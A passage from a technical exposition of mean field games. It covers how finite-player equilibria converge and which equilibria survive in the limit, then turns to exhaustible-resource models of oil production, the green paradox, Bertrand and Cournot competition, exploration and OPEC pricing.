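In the equilibrium where each hiker responds only to their own position, everyone follows the mean field rule exactly, for every N. The others' positions are independent of the hiker's own, so the random deviation of their average from its expected value adds a fixed amount to the final cost, which the hiker cannot change. With starting points spread as before and no noise, this amount is 0.056 with ten hikers and 0.005 with a hundred.

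More general results confirm that the three kinds of equilibrium get closer as the number of players grows. According to Lam and Mészáros, earlier work measured the differences between all three when the cost splits into one part for the player's control and another for the population. Jackson and Mészáros compared open-loop and closed-loop equilibria without this restriction and allowed players to interact through their controls.

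Lam and Mészáros add existence, uniqueness and convergence results for own-state-only equilibria when players interact through their controls. A player in such a game can't observe what the others do, but can work out how a rival would act at each possible position and average over the positions. The main assumption is a relaxed form of displacement monotonicity. The players need not be interchangeable for existence and uniqueness. Noise is optional. If there is none and the starting points are fixed, own-state-only and open-loop equilibria coincide, because the players have no random events to respond to.

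For interchangeable players whose starting positions have the same distribution and few extreme values, the average squared distance between finite-game and mean field paths is at most of order N^(−1/2) in up to three dimensions and N^(−2/d) in more than four, and the same bound holds for the controls. In ten dimensions, a hundred times as many players reduce the bound by a factor of only 2.5. Bayraktar and Horikawa's faster rate depends on their smoothness assumption, under which sampling errors largely cancel, as in an average. Lam and Mészáros's bound includes the full distance between a random sample and the distribution it comes from.

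## Which equilibrium survives when the limit has several

Most of the convergence rates above rely on a condition that gives the limit game a single equilibrium. When players like to be where others are, the limit can have several equilibria even if every finite game has only one. Compactness arguments like Lacker's show that the finite equilibria approach weak equilibria of the limit, but not which ones. Researchers have identified which ones for a few games simple enough to analyse almost completely, and in 2026 for a wider class.

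### A reward for ending with the majority

Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) studied a game with two states, 1 and −1, in *On the convergence problem in mean field games*. Each player chooses the rate a at which it jumps to the other state, and pays ½a² per unit of time. Let m be the share of players in state 1 minus the share in state −1, so m = 0.2 means that 60% are in state 1 and 40% are in state −1. At the final time T, a player in state x pays −m(T)x. With that split, each player in the majority earns 0.2 and each player in the minority pays 0.2. This final cost is the reverse of what Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition requires.

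Suppose everyone expects a final value M above zero. Players in state 1 then stay there. For a player in state −1, switching saves an expected cost z(t), which satisfies dz/dt = z²/2 with z(T) = 2M, and so

z(t) = 2M / (1 + M(T − t)).

This is also the best jump rate. By time T, jumping at this rate has divided the share of players in state −1 by (1 + MT)². The expectation is therefore correct if

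1 − M = (1 − m₀) / (1 + MT)²,

where m₀ is the value of m at the start. The mirror image of this equation covers negative M.

From an even split, M = 0 is always an equilibrium, because nobody has a reason to move if nobody expects a majority. If players expect a small M, their moves produce an actual value of about 2MT. If T is less than ½, this is smaller than expected, and M = 0 is the only equilibrium. If T is greater than ½, it is larger than expected, and two more equilibria appear, one for each possible majority. With T = 2, the majority ends up with 93% of the players.

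If the population starts unevenly split, the extra equilibria appear only at longer horizons. Starting from a 60–40 split, the game has one equilibrium up to about T = 1.02 and three beyond that. With T = 2, the share in state 1 starts at 60% and ends at 95%, 47% or 8%, depending on the equilibrium.

### Where the master equation breaks down

In this game, the master equation reduces to an equation for a single function Z(s, m), the advantage of being in state 1 when the current split is m and s units of time remain:

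∂ₛZ + ∂ₘ(m Z|Z|/2 − Z²/2) = 0, with Z(0, m) = 2m.

This is a scalar conservation law, an equation whose solutions often start smooth and then develop jumps. At an even split (m = 0), the slope of Z in m is 2/(1 − 2s), where s is the time left. The slope is 2 at the end of the game, 4 at s = 1/4, and infinite at s = 1/2. For larger s, Z jumps at m = 0. When s = 2, it goes from −0.63 just below an even split to 0.63 just above it, so a tiny change in the crowd reverses which state is better.

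Once jumps are allowed, the equation can have many solutions. Mathematicians usually select one with an entropy condition, which limits the kinds of jumps a solution can have. Adding a little diffusion to the equation makes the solution smooth, and letting the diffusion vanish then gives the same entropy solution. In the two-state game, this solution corresponds to the equilibrium in which the current majority keeps its lead.

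### The majority grows

The game with N players who observe one another has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Cecchin and colleagues proved that in this equilibrium, a player who agrees with the majority of the others never switches. The majority can therefore only grow, which rules out the paths from 60% to 47% or 8%. Away from an even split, the players' values converge to the entropy solution with an error of at most C/N, and their paths converge at the rate N^(−1/2). The proof relies on the majority never changing sides and does not use the entropy condition.

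The constants in these bounds grow without limit as the start approaches an even split, because chance can then decide which side has the majority. If each player starts in state 1 with probability 60%, then with 25 players there is a 15% chance that most start in state −1, and that majority then grows instead. With 100 players, the chance is below 2%.

Suppose that 100 players start with exactly 50 in each state. Each of them sees 50 of the other 99 in the opposite state, and so wants to switch. The first to switch creates a majority, which nobody then leaves. In simulations from a balanced start, each side won with probability ½, whereas in the equilibrium with M = 0 the population stays evenly split. Cecchin and colleagues left the proof of this random limit open.

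### Adding a common shock and removing it

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018) proved such a result for players on a line in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*. In a simple case of their model, each player starts at 0 and incurs a penalty of ½α² + ½X² per unit of time until T = 1, where α is the player's control and X is their position. Each then incurs a final penalty of ½(X − h)². The target h is M/0.3, cut off at −1 and 1, where M is the population's mean final position. There are three equilibria, with M equal to −0.43, 0 and 0.43.

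Common noise of any strength gives this game exactly one equilibrium. A shock moves the whole population off zero, which makes one direction more likely than the other, and players respond by moving that way. As the noise weakens, the equilibrium converges to a random one, which ends at −0.43 or 0.43 with probability ½ each. The open-loop game without common noise has the same limit as N goes to infinity. The players' individual noises do not quite cancel in a finite population, and their average acts like a common noise of strength σ/√N.

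The middle equilibrium never appears in either limit, although each player's expected cost is 0.28 lower there than in the other two. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom warn against choosing equilibria by their cost, because one can add any function of M to everyone's cost without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, subtracting 2M² from each player's cost would leave all three equilibria unchanged but give the two outer ones the lowest cost.

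A population that starts slightly to the right of zero should approach only the equilibrium that stays on the right. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom sketch how to extend their proof to this case. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (Cecchin and Delarue, 2020) applies the vanishing-noise method to games with any finite number of states.

### A bank run that cannot stop halfway

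Finite games can have several equilibria too. In *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, Marcel Nutz, Jaime San Martín and Xiaowei Tan study depositors who decide when to withdraw their money from a bank. A depositor earns interest at rate r and estimates the risk of default as Y + cρ, where Y is a private signal and ρ is the share of depositors who have already left. Leaving is optimal once this estimate reaches r. While the signals stay constant, a share u is a mean field equilibrium if exactly that share of depositors has Y + cu ≥ r.

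Let r = c = 1, and let the signals lie between 0 and 1 with a triangular density that peaks at 2 at the midpoint. In equilibrium, none, half or all of the n depositors leave. When about half have left, one more departure raises the others' estimates by 1/n. On average, this makes two more of them want to leave, so a run that gets this far is unlikely to stop there. In simulations with 10,000 depositors, only about 12.5% of the signal draws allowed any equilibrium near one half. For large n, the probability of such an equilibrium is at most e⁻², or about 13.5%.

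Nutz and colleagues prove more generally that a mean field equilibrium is a limit of N-player equilibria if each departure triggers fewer than one further departure on average, and is not a limit if each triggers more than one over some interval of time. In the example, both the equilibrium where nobody leaves and the one where everybody leaves survive, so a large population does not by itself determine whether there will be a run.

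They also give a case where the lowest equilibrium becomes random. Each depositor's signal is ½ or 2 with equal probability. In one mean field equilibrium, exactly the depositors with signal 2 leave. In a finite population, however, at least half the depositors have signal 2 about half the time, and their departure then makes everyone else leave. Leaving only with signal 2 is still an approximate equilibrium, but no sequence of exact equilibria converges to it.

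### Critical points and minimisers

In a potential game, the mean field equilibria are critical points of one overall cost. In the two-state game, this overall cost is the average cost of effort minus ½m(T)². At an equilibrium with m(T) = M, it equals M²(T − ½ − T|M|). The table below compares the three equilibria for T = 2 and a 60–40 start. The third column shows whether players who start with a slightly wrong expectation return to the equilibrium when they repeatedly respond to the latest outcome.

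| Final share in state 1 | Overall cost | Stable under repeated best responses | Limit of finite games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.238 | yes | yes |
| 47% | 0.006 | no | no |
| 8% | −0.111 | yes | no |

Cecchin and colleagues proved that the finite games approach the minimiser of the overall cost from every uneven start. In the example on the line, the minimisers also survive: the overall cost is −0.07 for the two outer equilibria and 0 for the middle one. The players' own costs, however, are higher in the outer equilibria than in the middle one.

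These examples suggest the conjecture that, for all potential games, equilibria of the finite games approach only minimisers of the overall cost as N grows. It isn't obvious why this should be true, since each player minimises its own cost and the finite games usually have no exact potential.

*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) proves the conjecture for a class of open-loop games in any number of dimensions. Each player's velocity is linear in the player's state and control, and the cost is quadratic in them, but the population mean can enter the cost nonlinearly through the gradients of two functions f and g. The proof requires individual noise and assumes that these gradients and their derivatives are bounded and change at a limited rate. It also assumes a bound on how fast the second derivatives shrink far from the origin.

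Averaging the players' optimality conditions gives the optimality condition for a single controller who steers the average state, subject to noise of strength σ/√N, and minimises the overall cost plus terms of order 1/N. The average state of N self-interested players therefore moves exactly as this controller would steer it. As N grows, the noise and the extra terms vanish, so any limit must minimise the overall cost. For almost every starting mean there is only one minimiser, and the average path converges to it. The same argument works when common noise vanishes.

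If there are several minimisers, symmetry can determine their probabilities. Cecchin and Dianetti give an example in which the players start around the origin of a plane and want to go wherever the group goes. Every direction is equally good, and in the limit the group moves in a uniformly random one. Staying at the origin is also an equilibrium, but the finite games do not approach it.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it doesn't cover closed-loop play or costs that depend on more than the population's mean. Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, allow a much wider range of costs, as well as common noise and interaction through controls. They use a function that changes by the same amount as a player's cost, to within α, whenever that player alone deviates. Minimising this function gives an approximate equilibrium. If α vanishes as N grows,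 which happens exactly when the limit is a potential game, any limit of these approximate equilibria minimises the overall cost. But the result applies only to equilibria found by minimising the function. Other equilibria could still approach a different critical point, so the general conjecture remains open.

### Computing one equilibrium out of several

Solving the mean field equations numerically usually gives one equilibrium, which depends on the initial guess. In the earlier example with a 60–40 start and T = 2, if the first guess is that 25% of players will end in state 1, repeated best responses give 15%, 10% and 9%, and settle at 8%. Any first guess below 47% leads to the same result. The 8% outcome satisfies every condition for a mean field equilibrium, but large finite games end with about 95% of players in state 1.

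Stability under repeated best responses is therefore not enough to identify the right equilibrium. Hajek and Livesay (2019), in *On non-unique solutions in mean field games*, found evidence that in their two-state game, the limits of finite-player equilibria are exactly the stable equilibria. There can be more than one stable equilibrium, and *Two-point boundary value problems for quasi-monotone dynamical systems* (2025) proves that a class of games without noise has at least two. In a potential game, a better approach is to start from several guesses and keep the equilibrium with the lowest overall cost, though outside the cases above this relies on the conjecture.

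If two equilibria tie, the prediction should give a probability for each. Simulations of the two-state game from a balanced start average 50% of players in each state, but almost no individual run has that split. When the start is only nearly balanced and there are a few dozen players, solving the finite game directly is safer, and this is feasible with two states.

How much selection matters also depends on how the model is used. An engineer who programs the players can choose any of the equilibria, since each is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. This also limits how well selection results predict behavior, because they assume that players act on even tiny gains. If real people ignore such gains, a large group that expects the 8% outcome might still produce it.

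## Oil producers who take the market price as given

Each oil producer has to decide how fast to sell a stock that nothing will replenish. The more the others sell today, the lower today's price and the better it is to wait. Games like this, in which players prefer to do the opposite of what the others do, rarely have more than one equilibrium. Guéant, Lasry and Lions used oil production as one of the main examples in their 2011 lecture notes, and *On mean field games models for exhaustible commodities trade* (2018) credits them with introducing this type of model.

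### Hotelling's rule

In 1931, the economist Harold Hotelling worked out when owners across a whole market would sell a limited resource such as oil. Suppose that a barrel costs $10 to extract and sells for $30. Its owner can sell it now and invest the $20 profit at 5% interest, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the profit on a barrel will grow by more than 5% a year, every owner prefers to wait, and the shortage raises today's price. If it will grow by less, every owner sells at once, and today's price falls. Owners are willing to sell some oil now and some later only if the profit on a barrel grows at the interest rate.

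*On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) gives the general rule that, in a competitive equilibrium, the market price minus the marginal cost of extraction must rise at the rate of interest. This difference is the rent, the value of a barrel left in the ground. In the example, the rent rises from $20 to $33 in ten years, while the price rises from $30 to $43, or only 3.6% a year, because the extraction cost stays at $10. The size of the stock determines the initial rent. If the rent starts too low, the oil runs out while people still want to buy it at the market price, and if it starts too high, some oil is never sold.

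The simplest form of the rule implies that output falls from the first day, because the price always rises and buyers respond by using less. But world oil output grew for most of the twentieth century.

### Producers with different reserves

In the mean field model there is a continuum of producers, which one can think of as individual oil fields, with different initial reserves. A producer who extracts at rate q pays

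C(q) = αq + βq²/2

per unit of time. (Here α is a cost and q is the control.) The marginal cost is α + βq, so extracting quickly is expensive, and β describes how tight the limits on capacity are. Buyers demand

D(t, p) = W e^(gt) p^(−γ)

at price p. The size of the market, W, grows at rate g along with the world economy, and γ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. At each moment the price equates demand with total output.

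Each producer maximises discounted profits and takes the future path of the price as given. This is a reasonable approximation when there are many producers. If one of 1,000 similar producers halved its output and nobody else reacted, world supply would fall by 0.05% and the price would rise by about 0.04%. Producers with market power would have to take their own effect on the price into account.

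Suppose first that reserves are known exactly. A producer can always move the sale of one barrel from one date to another. At the best plan this brings no gain, so the discounted profit on the last barrel sold must be the same at every date when the producer is active. That gives

p(t) = α + βq(t) + λe^(rt),

where r is the interest rate. The price equals marginal cost plus a rent that grows at the rate of interest, as in Hotelling's rule. The producer stops when the rent has grown to p − α, and the constant λ must be such that the reserves run out at that moment.

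The constant λ depends on the producer's initial reserves and is higher for small producers. Suppose the price stays at $50, with α = 10 and β = 100. A field with reserves of 2.9 runs for 20 years, and one with 9.1 runs for 40. Each earns $40 on its final barrel, because output has fallen almost to zero by then and extraction costs $10. An extra barrel in the ground extends the life of the field slightly, so it is worth $40 discounted from the closing date, which is $14.70 for the small field and $5.40 for the large one.

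The small field therefore has more reason to hold back oil. The large field has three times the reserves but initially produces only 37% more, 0.35 a year compared with 0.25. Its higher output raises its marginal cost, which leaves less of the price as rent. If marginal cost did not depend on output (β = 0), all the fields would have the same rent, as in Hotelling's market. Here the rents can differ permanently because nobody can move oil from a large field to a small one.

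In this version, a planner who maximised the discounted value of oil to its buyers, minus extraction costs, would choose the same output for each field as its producer does. The game is therefore a potential game, and the overall quantity being maximised is the true total benefit, unlike in the example of the two roads. This quantity is strictly concave in the output plans, so there is only one equilibrium. *Mean Field Games and Oil Production* (Guéant, Lasry and Lions, 2010) begins with an optimisation model of this kind and solves it with the classical Euler–Lagrange conditions for an optimal path.

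### Why output rises and then falls

In a numerical example, Guéant, Lasry and Lions set the interest rate to 5%, world growth to 2%, α to 10, β to 100, the elasticity of demand to 1.2 and W to 40, over 150 years. They raise the rent for producers whose plans use more oil than they have, and raise the price at dates when demand exceeds supply, until plans match reserves and supply matches demand. In the resulting equilibrium, total output first rises and then falls, like the "peak oil" curves that the geologist M. King Hubbert made famous.

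Output peaks when the rent makes up one third of the price. At a fixed price, demand grows by 2% a year, so the price must rise by 2/1.2, or about 1.7%, a year to keep output constant. When output is constant, so is marginal cost, and only the rent grows, at 5% a year. This raises the price by 1.7% a year if the rent is one third of it. While the rent's share is smaller, the price rises too slowly to offset the growth in demand and output increases, but once the share passes one third, output declines. With unequal reserves, the same condition applies to the average rent, as long as no producer has run out.

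The next table shows the path for the same parameters if each producer has the same reserves, about 33, or 92 years of output at the initial rate.

| Year | Price ($) | Rent ($) | Output per producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 6 | 0.356 |
| 30 | 76 | 25 | 0.405 |
| 50 | 115 | 69 | 0.365 |
| 70 | 221 | 187 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 855 | 836 | 0.090 |

Output peaks after 30 years, when producers still have almost two thirds of their oil. It would fall from the start if demand were not growing, or if oil were so scarce that the initial rent exceeded a third of the price. If the stock were unlimited, there would be no rent and output would keep growing.

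Guéant, Lasry and Lions chose these parameters to give plausible prices and did not fit them to data, so the example explains how a peak can arise but does not predict when one will. It also leaves out the discovery of new fields, which is a serious omission for a model of the oil price. Adjusted for inflation, oil was cheaper in 1970 than in 1920 because the industry kept finding more of it. In *A Long-Term Mathematical Model for Mining Industries* (2016), Achdou, Giraud, Lasry and Lions gave producers a second control, investment in prospecting and new extraction facilities, and calibrated the model to historical data.

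### Uncertain reserves and the two equations

Real producers do not know exactly how much oil they have. In the version with noise, a producer's reserves X follow

dX = −q dt + νX dB,

where B is the producer's individual noise and ν is its strength. One can think of the noise as good or bad news about the size of the field. Let u(t, x) be the greatest expected profit that a producer with reserves x can still earn. The HJB equation is

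∂ₜu + (ν²/2) x² ∂ₓₓu + max over q ≥ 0 of [p(t)q − C(q) − q ∂ₓu] = ru.

Selling one more barrel brings in p(t), but costs α + βq to extract and leaves one barrel fewer, which is worth ∂ₓu. The slope ∂ₓu is therefore the rent, and the best output is

q*(t, x) = (p(t) − α − ∂ₓu)/β,

or zero if this is negative. The Kolmogorov equation for the distribution of reserves m is

∂ₜm − (ν²/2) ∂ₓₓ(x²m) − ∂ₓ(q*m) = 0.

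The only remaining unknown is the price, which must satisfy

∫ q*(t, x) m(t, x) dx = D(t, p(t)).

These are the backward and forward equations of the standard model, with profits in place of costs and with discounting. The difference is that the producers interact through their controls, which are the amounts of oil they sell. Each producer cares how much the others sell, because their sales determine the price, but not how much oil they have in the ground, so the distribution m does not appear in the HJB equation.

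The second fixed-point problem such interaction creates is easy to solve here. For a given value function, producers sell more and buyers want less as the price rises, so exactly one price clears the market. The price path remains predictable because the noise affects each producer separately. Common noise, such as a new drilling technique that affects all fields, would make the path random.

Noise also changes Hotelling's rule. A barrel left in the ground might turn out to be 1.1 barrels or 0.9, but a producer who finds more oil than expected values each barrel less, since it will take longer to sell them all. The rent must therefore grow faster than the interest rate r, on average, to make waiting worthwhile. Differentiating the HJB equation shows that its expected growth rate is r plus ν² times the percentage by which the rent falls when reserves rise by 1%. If r is 5%, ν is 0.1 and the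 rent falls by 0.5%, the rent grows at 5.5% a year on average.

### The fear of being last

Guéant, Lasry and Lions also consider producers who fear being the last to sell, for example because their oil might lose its value before they can extract it. Such a producer cares about its rank in the distribution of remaining reserves. A simple way to model this is to subtract κM(t, x) from the profit per unit of time, where M(t, x) is the share of producers with less oil left than x, and κ measures the strength of this fear.

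With this term, producers look at one another's reserves as well as the price, so m enters the HJB equation directly. Without noise, the rent of an active producer now grows at the rate

r ∂ₓu + κ m(t, x)

instead of r ∂ₓu. The second term is the cost of keeping a barrel that could have moved the producer down the ranking. It is largest where many producers have similar reserves, since a few barrels then make a big difference to a producer's rank. For a given price path the rent must still reach p − α when the field closes, so faster growth means that it starts lower, and producers sell more at first.

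In equilibrium this extra supply lowers early prices. The producers as a group gain nothing in return, because their average rank stays at one half until one of them runs out, however fast they sell.

### Renewable competitors and an early rise in emissions

Buyers would have looked for a substitute well before the price reached the $855 a barrel in the table above. The 2010 paper by Guéant and colleagues adds renewable energy producers who might enter the market, and discusses whether subsidizing them is useful. A subsidy hastens the end of oil, but oil producers anticipate this and expect lower future prices. Oil in the ground is then worth less to them today, so they sell more of it now, which can raise emissions in the early years. Economists call this the green paradox.

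A simpler market gives an idea of the size of the effect. Oil costs $10 a barrel to extract, however fast it is extracted, and the stock of oil is 989 barrels. At a price of p dollars a barrel, buyers want 110 − p barrels a year. The interest rate is 5%. Renewable energy is a perfect substitute, available in any quantity at $90. The oil price rises until it reaches $90 just as the oil runs out. A permanent subsidy reduces the price of renewables to $70.

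| | Renewables at $90 | Renewables at $70 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price today ($) | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Oil output today (barrels a year) | 70.6 | 73.9 |
| Years until oil runs out | 20.0 | 16.7 |

Oil output rises by almost 5% at once, although no renewable energy comes onto the market for another 16 years. The total amount of oil burned is the same in both cases. Some oil would stay in the ground only if the subsidy brought the price of renewables below $10.

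This last result assumes that every barrel is equally cheap to extract. According to *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018), if extraction becomes more expensive as reserves shrink, producers do not necessarily use all their oil, and a subsidy to renewables makes it attractive to leave more in the ground. Suppose there were also deposits that cost $80 a barrel to extract. Producers would eventually use them if renewables cost $90, but not if renewables cost $70. The subsidy then speeds up extraction in the short run but reduces the total. *Race to Burn the Last Ton of Carbon* reaches the same two conclusions for a subsidy designed to keep global warming below a cap, and finds that the short-run increase is larger when oil producers have less market power. In a calibrated model of imperfect competition by Benchekroun, van der Meijden and Withagen, initial emissions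 rise with the subsidy rate over some ranges and fall over others.

Oil prices provide some evidence of the effect. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found that oil futures prices fell when a US climate bill became more likely to pass. The falls were similar across delivery dates, as one would expect if the bill shifted the whole future path of prices. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2–4%. Oil futures also did worse than expected after two court rulings that pointed to lower future use of fossil fuels, and in months when the media paid more attention to climate policy.

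But producers need to keep drilling new wells to maintain their output, and of the models in this section, only the mining model accounts for this. If producers expect a climate policy to weaken demand, they may drill less, and output then falls even before the policy takes effect. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) estimate that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. They take the green paradox to predict the opposite, that companies would invest more now to sell their oil sooner.

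In *End of Oil*, Kellogg (2024) models both effects together and finds that, for the inputs with the best empirical support, the fall in investment outweighs the rush to sell. Anticipation of falling demand would raise total extraction substantially only if investments were short-lived and producers discounted future profits at a rate close to that on US Treasury bills. The discount rate matters because producers with a higher rate care less about prices far in the future. In the simple market above, with a rate of 10% instead of 5%, the same subsidy raises initial output by less than 2%. Kellogg's result concerns the total amount of oil extracted, so it is compatible with a temporary rise in consumption of the kind that Norman and Schlenker estimate.

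## Producers who compete, explore and face a dominant seller

In the price-taking model, all oil producers receive the same price and none of them can change it. Many sellers do have some control over their own price, because some of their customers stay when it rises a little. Chan and Sircar (2014), in *Bertrand & Cournot Mean Field Games*, modelled a continuum of such sellers. A producer who sells at rate q, while the average producer sells at rate Q, receives the price

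p = 1 − q − sQ.

Prices are scaled so that nobody pays more than 1. The parameter s measures how easily buyers substitute one producer's goods for another's. If s = 0, every producer has a monopoly in a separate market. If s = 2, a rise in average output lowers a producer's price twice as much as an equal rise in its own output. A single producer has no effect on Q, and so none on its rivals, but its output still affects its own price.

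### Choosing quantities or choosing prices

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to sell and the market determines their prices, while in Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and the market determines how much each one sells.

With few firms, Bertrand competition leads to lower prices than Cournot competition. A Bertrand firm that cuts its price expects its rivals to keep their prices and lose customers. A Cournot firm expects its rivals to keep selling the same amount, which means that their prices fall too. A price cut therefore attracts more customers under Bertrand competition. With s = ½ and no production costs, the Cournot price is 0.4 for any number of firms, while the Bertrand price is 0.333 with two firms, 0.395 with ten and 0.3996 with a hundred.

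Chan and Sircar show that the difference is of order 1/N and that the two games are identical in the continuum, including when reserves run down over time. In a large market, one firm's price cut takes so few customers from each rival that it hardly matters whether the rivals hold their prices or their sales fixed. But this limit keeps s fixed as N grows, which makes any two firms' goods almost unrelated. It does not cover identical goods, where two Bertrand competitors already push the price down to cost.

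### Producing until the reserves run out

A producer's reserves X follow dX = −q dt + σ dB until they reach zero, and then the producer leaves for good. If extraction is free and u(t, x) is the greatest expected profit from reserves x, the HJB equation is

∂ₜu + (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓu + max over q ≥ 0 of [q(1 − q − sQ(t) − ∂ₓu)] = ru, with u(t, 0) = 0.

As before, ∂ₓu is the rent. The best output is q* = ½(1 − sQ − ∂ₓu), or zero if this is negative. The Kolmogorov equation and the average output are

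∂ₜm − (σ²/2) ∂ₓₓm − ∂ₓ(q*m) = 0 and Q(t) = ∫ q*(t, x) m(t, x) dx.

With noise, m also satisfies m(t, 0) = 0. Because producers leave, m integrates to the share of producers still in the market, which can be less than 1. Those who have left contribute zero to Q, so each departure raises the price for the rest.

Graewe, Horst and Sircar (2021), in *A Maximum Principle approach to deterministic Mean Field Games of Control*, solved the version without noise explicitly. A producer with initial reserves x runs out at the time τ that satisfies

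τ − (1 − e^(−rτ))/r = 2x + sA(x).

Here A(x) is the average, over all producers, of the smaller of x and the producer's initial reserves. The left-hand side increases with τ, so a higher s delays exhaustion for every producer.

For example, let the interest rate r be 5%, and let half of the producers start with reserves of 5 and half with 20.

| | Reserves of 5 | Reserves of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until exhaustion, s = 0 | 24 | 59 |
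| Years until exhaustion, s = 2 | 37 | 85 |
| Initial output, s = 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Initial output, s = 2 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Rivals sell most in the early years, which keeps prices low then, so producers save more of their oil for later. With s = 2, the large producers' output rises from 0.26 to 0.30 by year 37, when the small producers run out of oil. Graewe and colleagues prove that total output never rises, even when some producers' output does.

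Chan and Sircar found the same slower depletion numerically with s = 0.3 and reserves spread over a continuous range. Total output starts lower than with s = 0 and is higher later, since the same stock has to last longer. Strong noise lowers the average price and shortens the game, because a producer whose reserves hit zero by chance cannot return. The noise also hides most of the effect of competition.

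"Competition" in these results means that goods are closer substitutes, which reduces the demand for each of them. If all producers have reserves of 5 and s = 2, they run out after 37 years as competitors, but after 48 years if they form a cartel to maximise their joint profit. Competition in the more usual sense, the absence of a monopoly, therefore speeds up depletion.

Chan and Sircar also used the continuum to approximate a market with only two firms, which start with reserves of 0.25 and 0.75. Extraction is somewhat slower in the approximation than in the two-firm game, but the paths are close. The comparison uses an approximate solution of the two-firm game that is valid for small s, so it provides little evidence about markets with close substitutes.

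### What exit does to the proofs

Jameson Graber and Alain Bensoussan proved in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for Bertrand and Cournot* (2016) that these equations have a smooth solution, and only one under an extra hypothesis, which amounts to a small enough s. Later work removed this restriction for prices that are linear in output. In *On mean field games models for exhaustible commodities trade*, Graber and Charafeddine Mouzouni prove existence and uniqueness for any positive s, over a fixed horizon and with a cap on reserves. Their uniqueness proof resembles Lasry and Lions's. If two equilibria have outputs q₁ and q₂, averages Q₁ and Q₂, and distributions m₁ and m₂, then

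∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) [∫ (q₁ − q₂)²(m₁ + m₂) dx + s(Q₁ − Q₂)²] dt ≤ 0.

Both squares must therefore be zero. The second square reflects that producers prefer to sell when others sell less. The game satisfies Kobeissi's monotonicity condition for interaction through controls for the same reason. For more general nonlinear models, the uniqueness proof in *Nonlocal Bertrand and Cournot mean field games* (2021) still requires s to be small.

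Graber and Mouzouni also prove that the mean field rule is an approximate equilibrium of the N-player Cournot game when N is large.

The finite game is harder to compare with its limit when producers can exit. The usual proofs pair each player with a hypothetical copy in the limit game and assume that small differences between their states have small effects. This assumption fails when reserves are near zero, because a producer with one barrel left is still in the market while a copy with none has left for good. In the finite game, the share of active producers also falls in jumps of 1/N at random times.

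Graber and Mouzouni first show that few producers are close to zero at any moment, so few can leave within a short time. They then use a notion of convergence that suits paths with jumps, especially paths that move in only one direction, such as the share of producers who have left. A subsequence of the finite populations must then converge, and its limit solves the Kolmogorov equation, which has only one solution. Like other compactness arguments, this gives no rate of convergence.

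A shorter argument does give one for this game. Each producer's output under the mean field rule depends only on its own reserves, so the rivals' outputs are independent draws, even if some are zero. Their average differs from Q by order N^(−1/2), and the gain from deviating is at most of that order. The argument would fail if common shocks hit all the producers or if producers reacted to each other's departures. Graber and Mouzouni expect their method to extend to common noise.

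### Looking for more oil

The models so far leave out the discoveries that kept oil cheap for much of the twentieth century. In *Mean Field Game Approach to Production and Exploration of Exhaustible Commodities*, Ludkovski and Yang (2017) let producers choose an exploration effort a as well as their output. Discoveries arrive at random at rate λ(t)a, and each adds a fixed amount δ to the producer's reserves. Effort costs κa + βa²/2. Every producer receives the same price, L − Q, and takes it as given.

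A discovery is worth u(t, x + δ) − u(t, x), so the best effort is

a* = [λ(t)(u(t, x + δ) − u(t, x)) − κ]/β,

or zero if this is negative. Producers with large reserves gain less from another discovery, so they explore less. Because a discovery moves a producer from x to x + δ in one jump, the equations at x also involve the values at x + δ and the density at x − δ, which makes them harder to solve.

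Ludkovski and Yang assume that λ(t) falls toward zero as the easy deposits run out. If κ is positive, exploration must eventually stop. The price never exceeds L, so a discovery is worth at most Lδ, while finding one costs at least κ/λ(t) on average. With a price cap of $100 a barrel and discoveries of a million barrels, nobody explores once the expected cost of a discovery exceeds $100 million.

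If λ is constant, the industry can settle into a state where discoveries balance extraction. The price and the distribution of reserves then stay constant, even though each producer's reserves keep changing. Chan and Sircar computed an example in *Fracking, Renewables & Mean Field Games*. Producers with more reserves sell more and explore less, and a typical producer repeatedly runs out, waits for a discovery and starts again.

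Ludkovski and Yang also study a limit in which discoveries are so small and frequent that exploration is no longer uncertain. At a constant price, producers in this limit would eventually hold no reserves and sell oil as they find it, since a barrel in the ground earns no interest. Producers in the stationary model therefore hold reserves only because discoveries are large and irregular.

### Building capacity

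Capacity can also limit output, even when there is plenty left to extract. The mining model of Achdou and colleagues takes this into account.

The role of capacity is easiest to see if the resource is unlimited. Suppose that a facility that can produce one barrel a year costs $100, that 10% of facilities wear out every year and that the interest rate is 5%. Investors then need $15 a barrel on top of running costs. If running costs are $10, the long-run price is $25. After an unexpected rise in demand, the price stays above $25 until producers have built enough new facilities. An unlimited resource has no scarcity rent, so the price does not rise at the interest rate as it does under Hotelling's rule.

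Achdou and colleagues' model can reproduce past developments with suitable parameters, but this is weaker evidence for the model than predicting data not used to calibrate it.

### OPEC, shale oil and the price fall of 2014

Chan and Sircar also use a mean field game to interpret the fall in the oil price from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to $49 in January 2015. Fracking companies in the United States had added nearly 4 million barrels a day to world output since 2008, and demand was weak. OPEC, the cartel that produced about 40% of the world's oil, decided at its meeting on 27 November 2014 not to cut its output, although many observers had expected it to. One explanation was that Saudi Arabia wanted to drive out the frackers, many of whom needed $60–80 a barrel to break even.

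In the model, the continuum of producers represents the OPEC members, which have cheap but limited reserves. A single large rival, representing shale oil or renewable energy, has unlimited reserves but a cost of c per unit. An oil producer's price is 1 − q − Q − R, where R is the rival's output, and the rival's price is 1 − R − Q. As long as Q ≥ 1 − c, the rival sells nothing because the price would not cover its cost, and economists call it blockaded.

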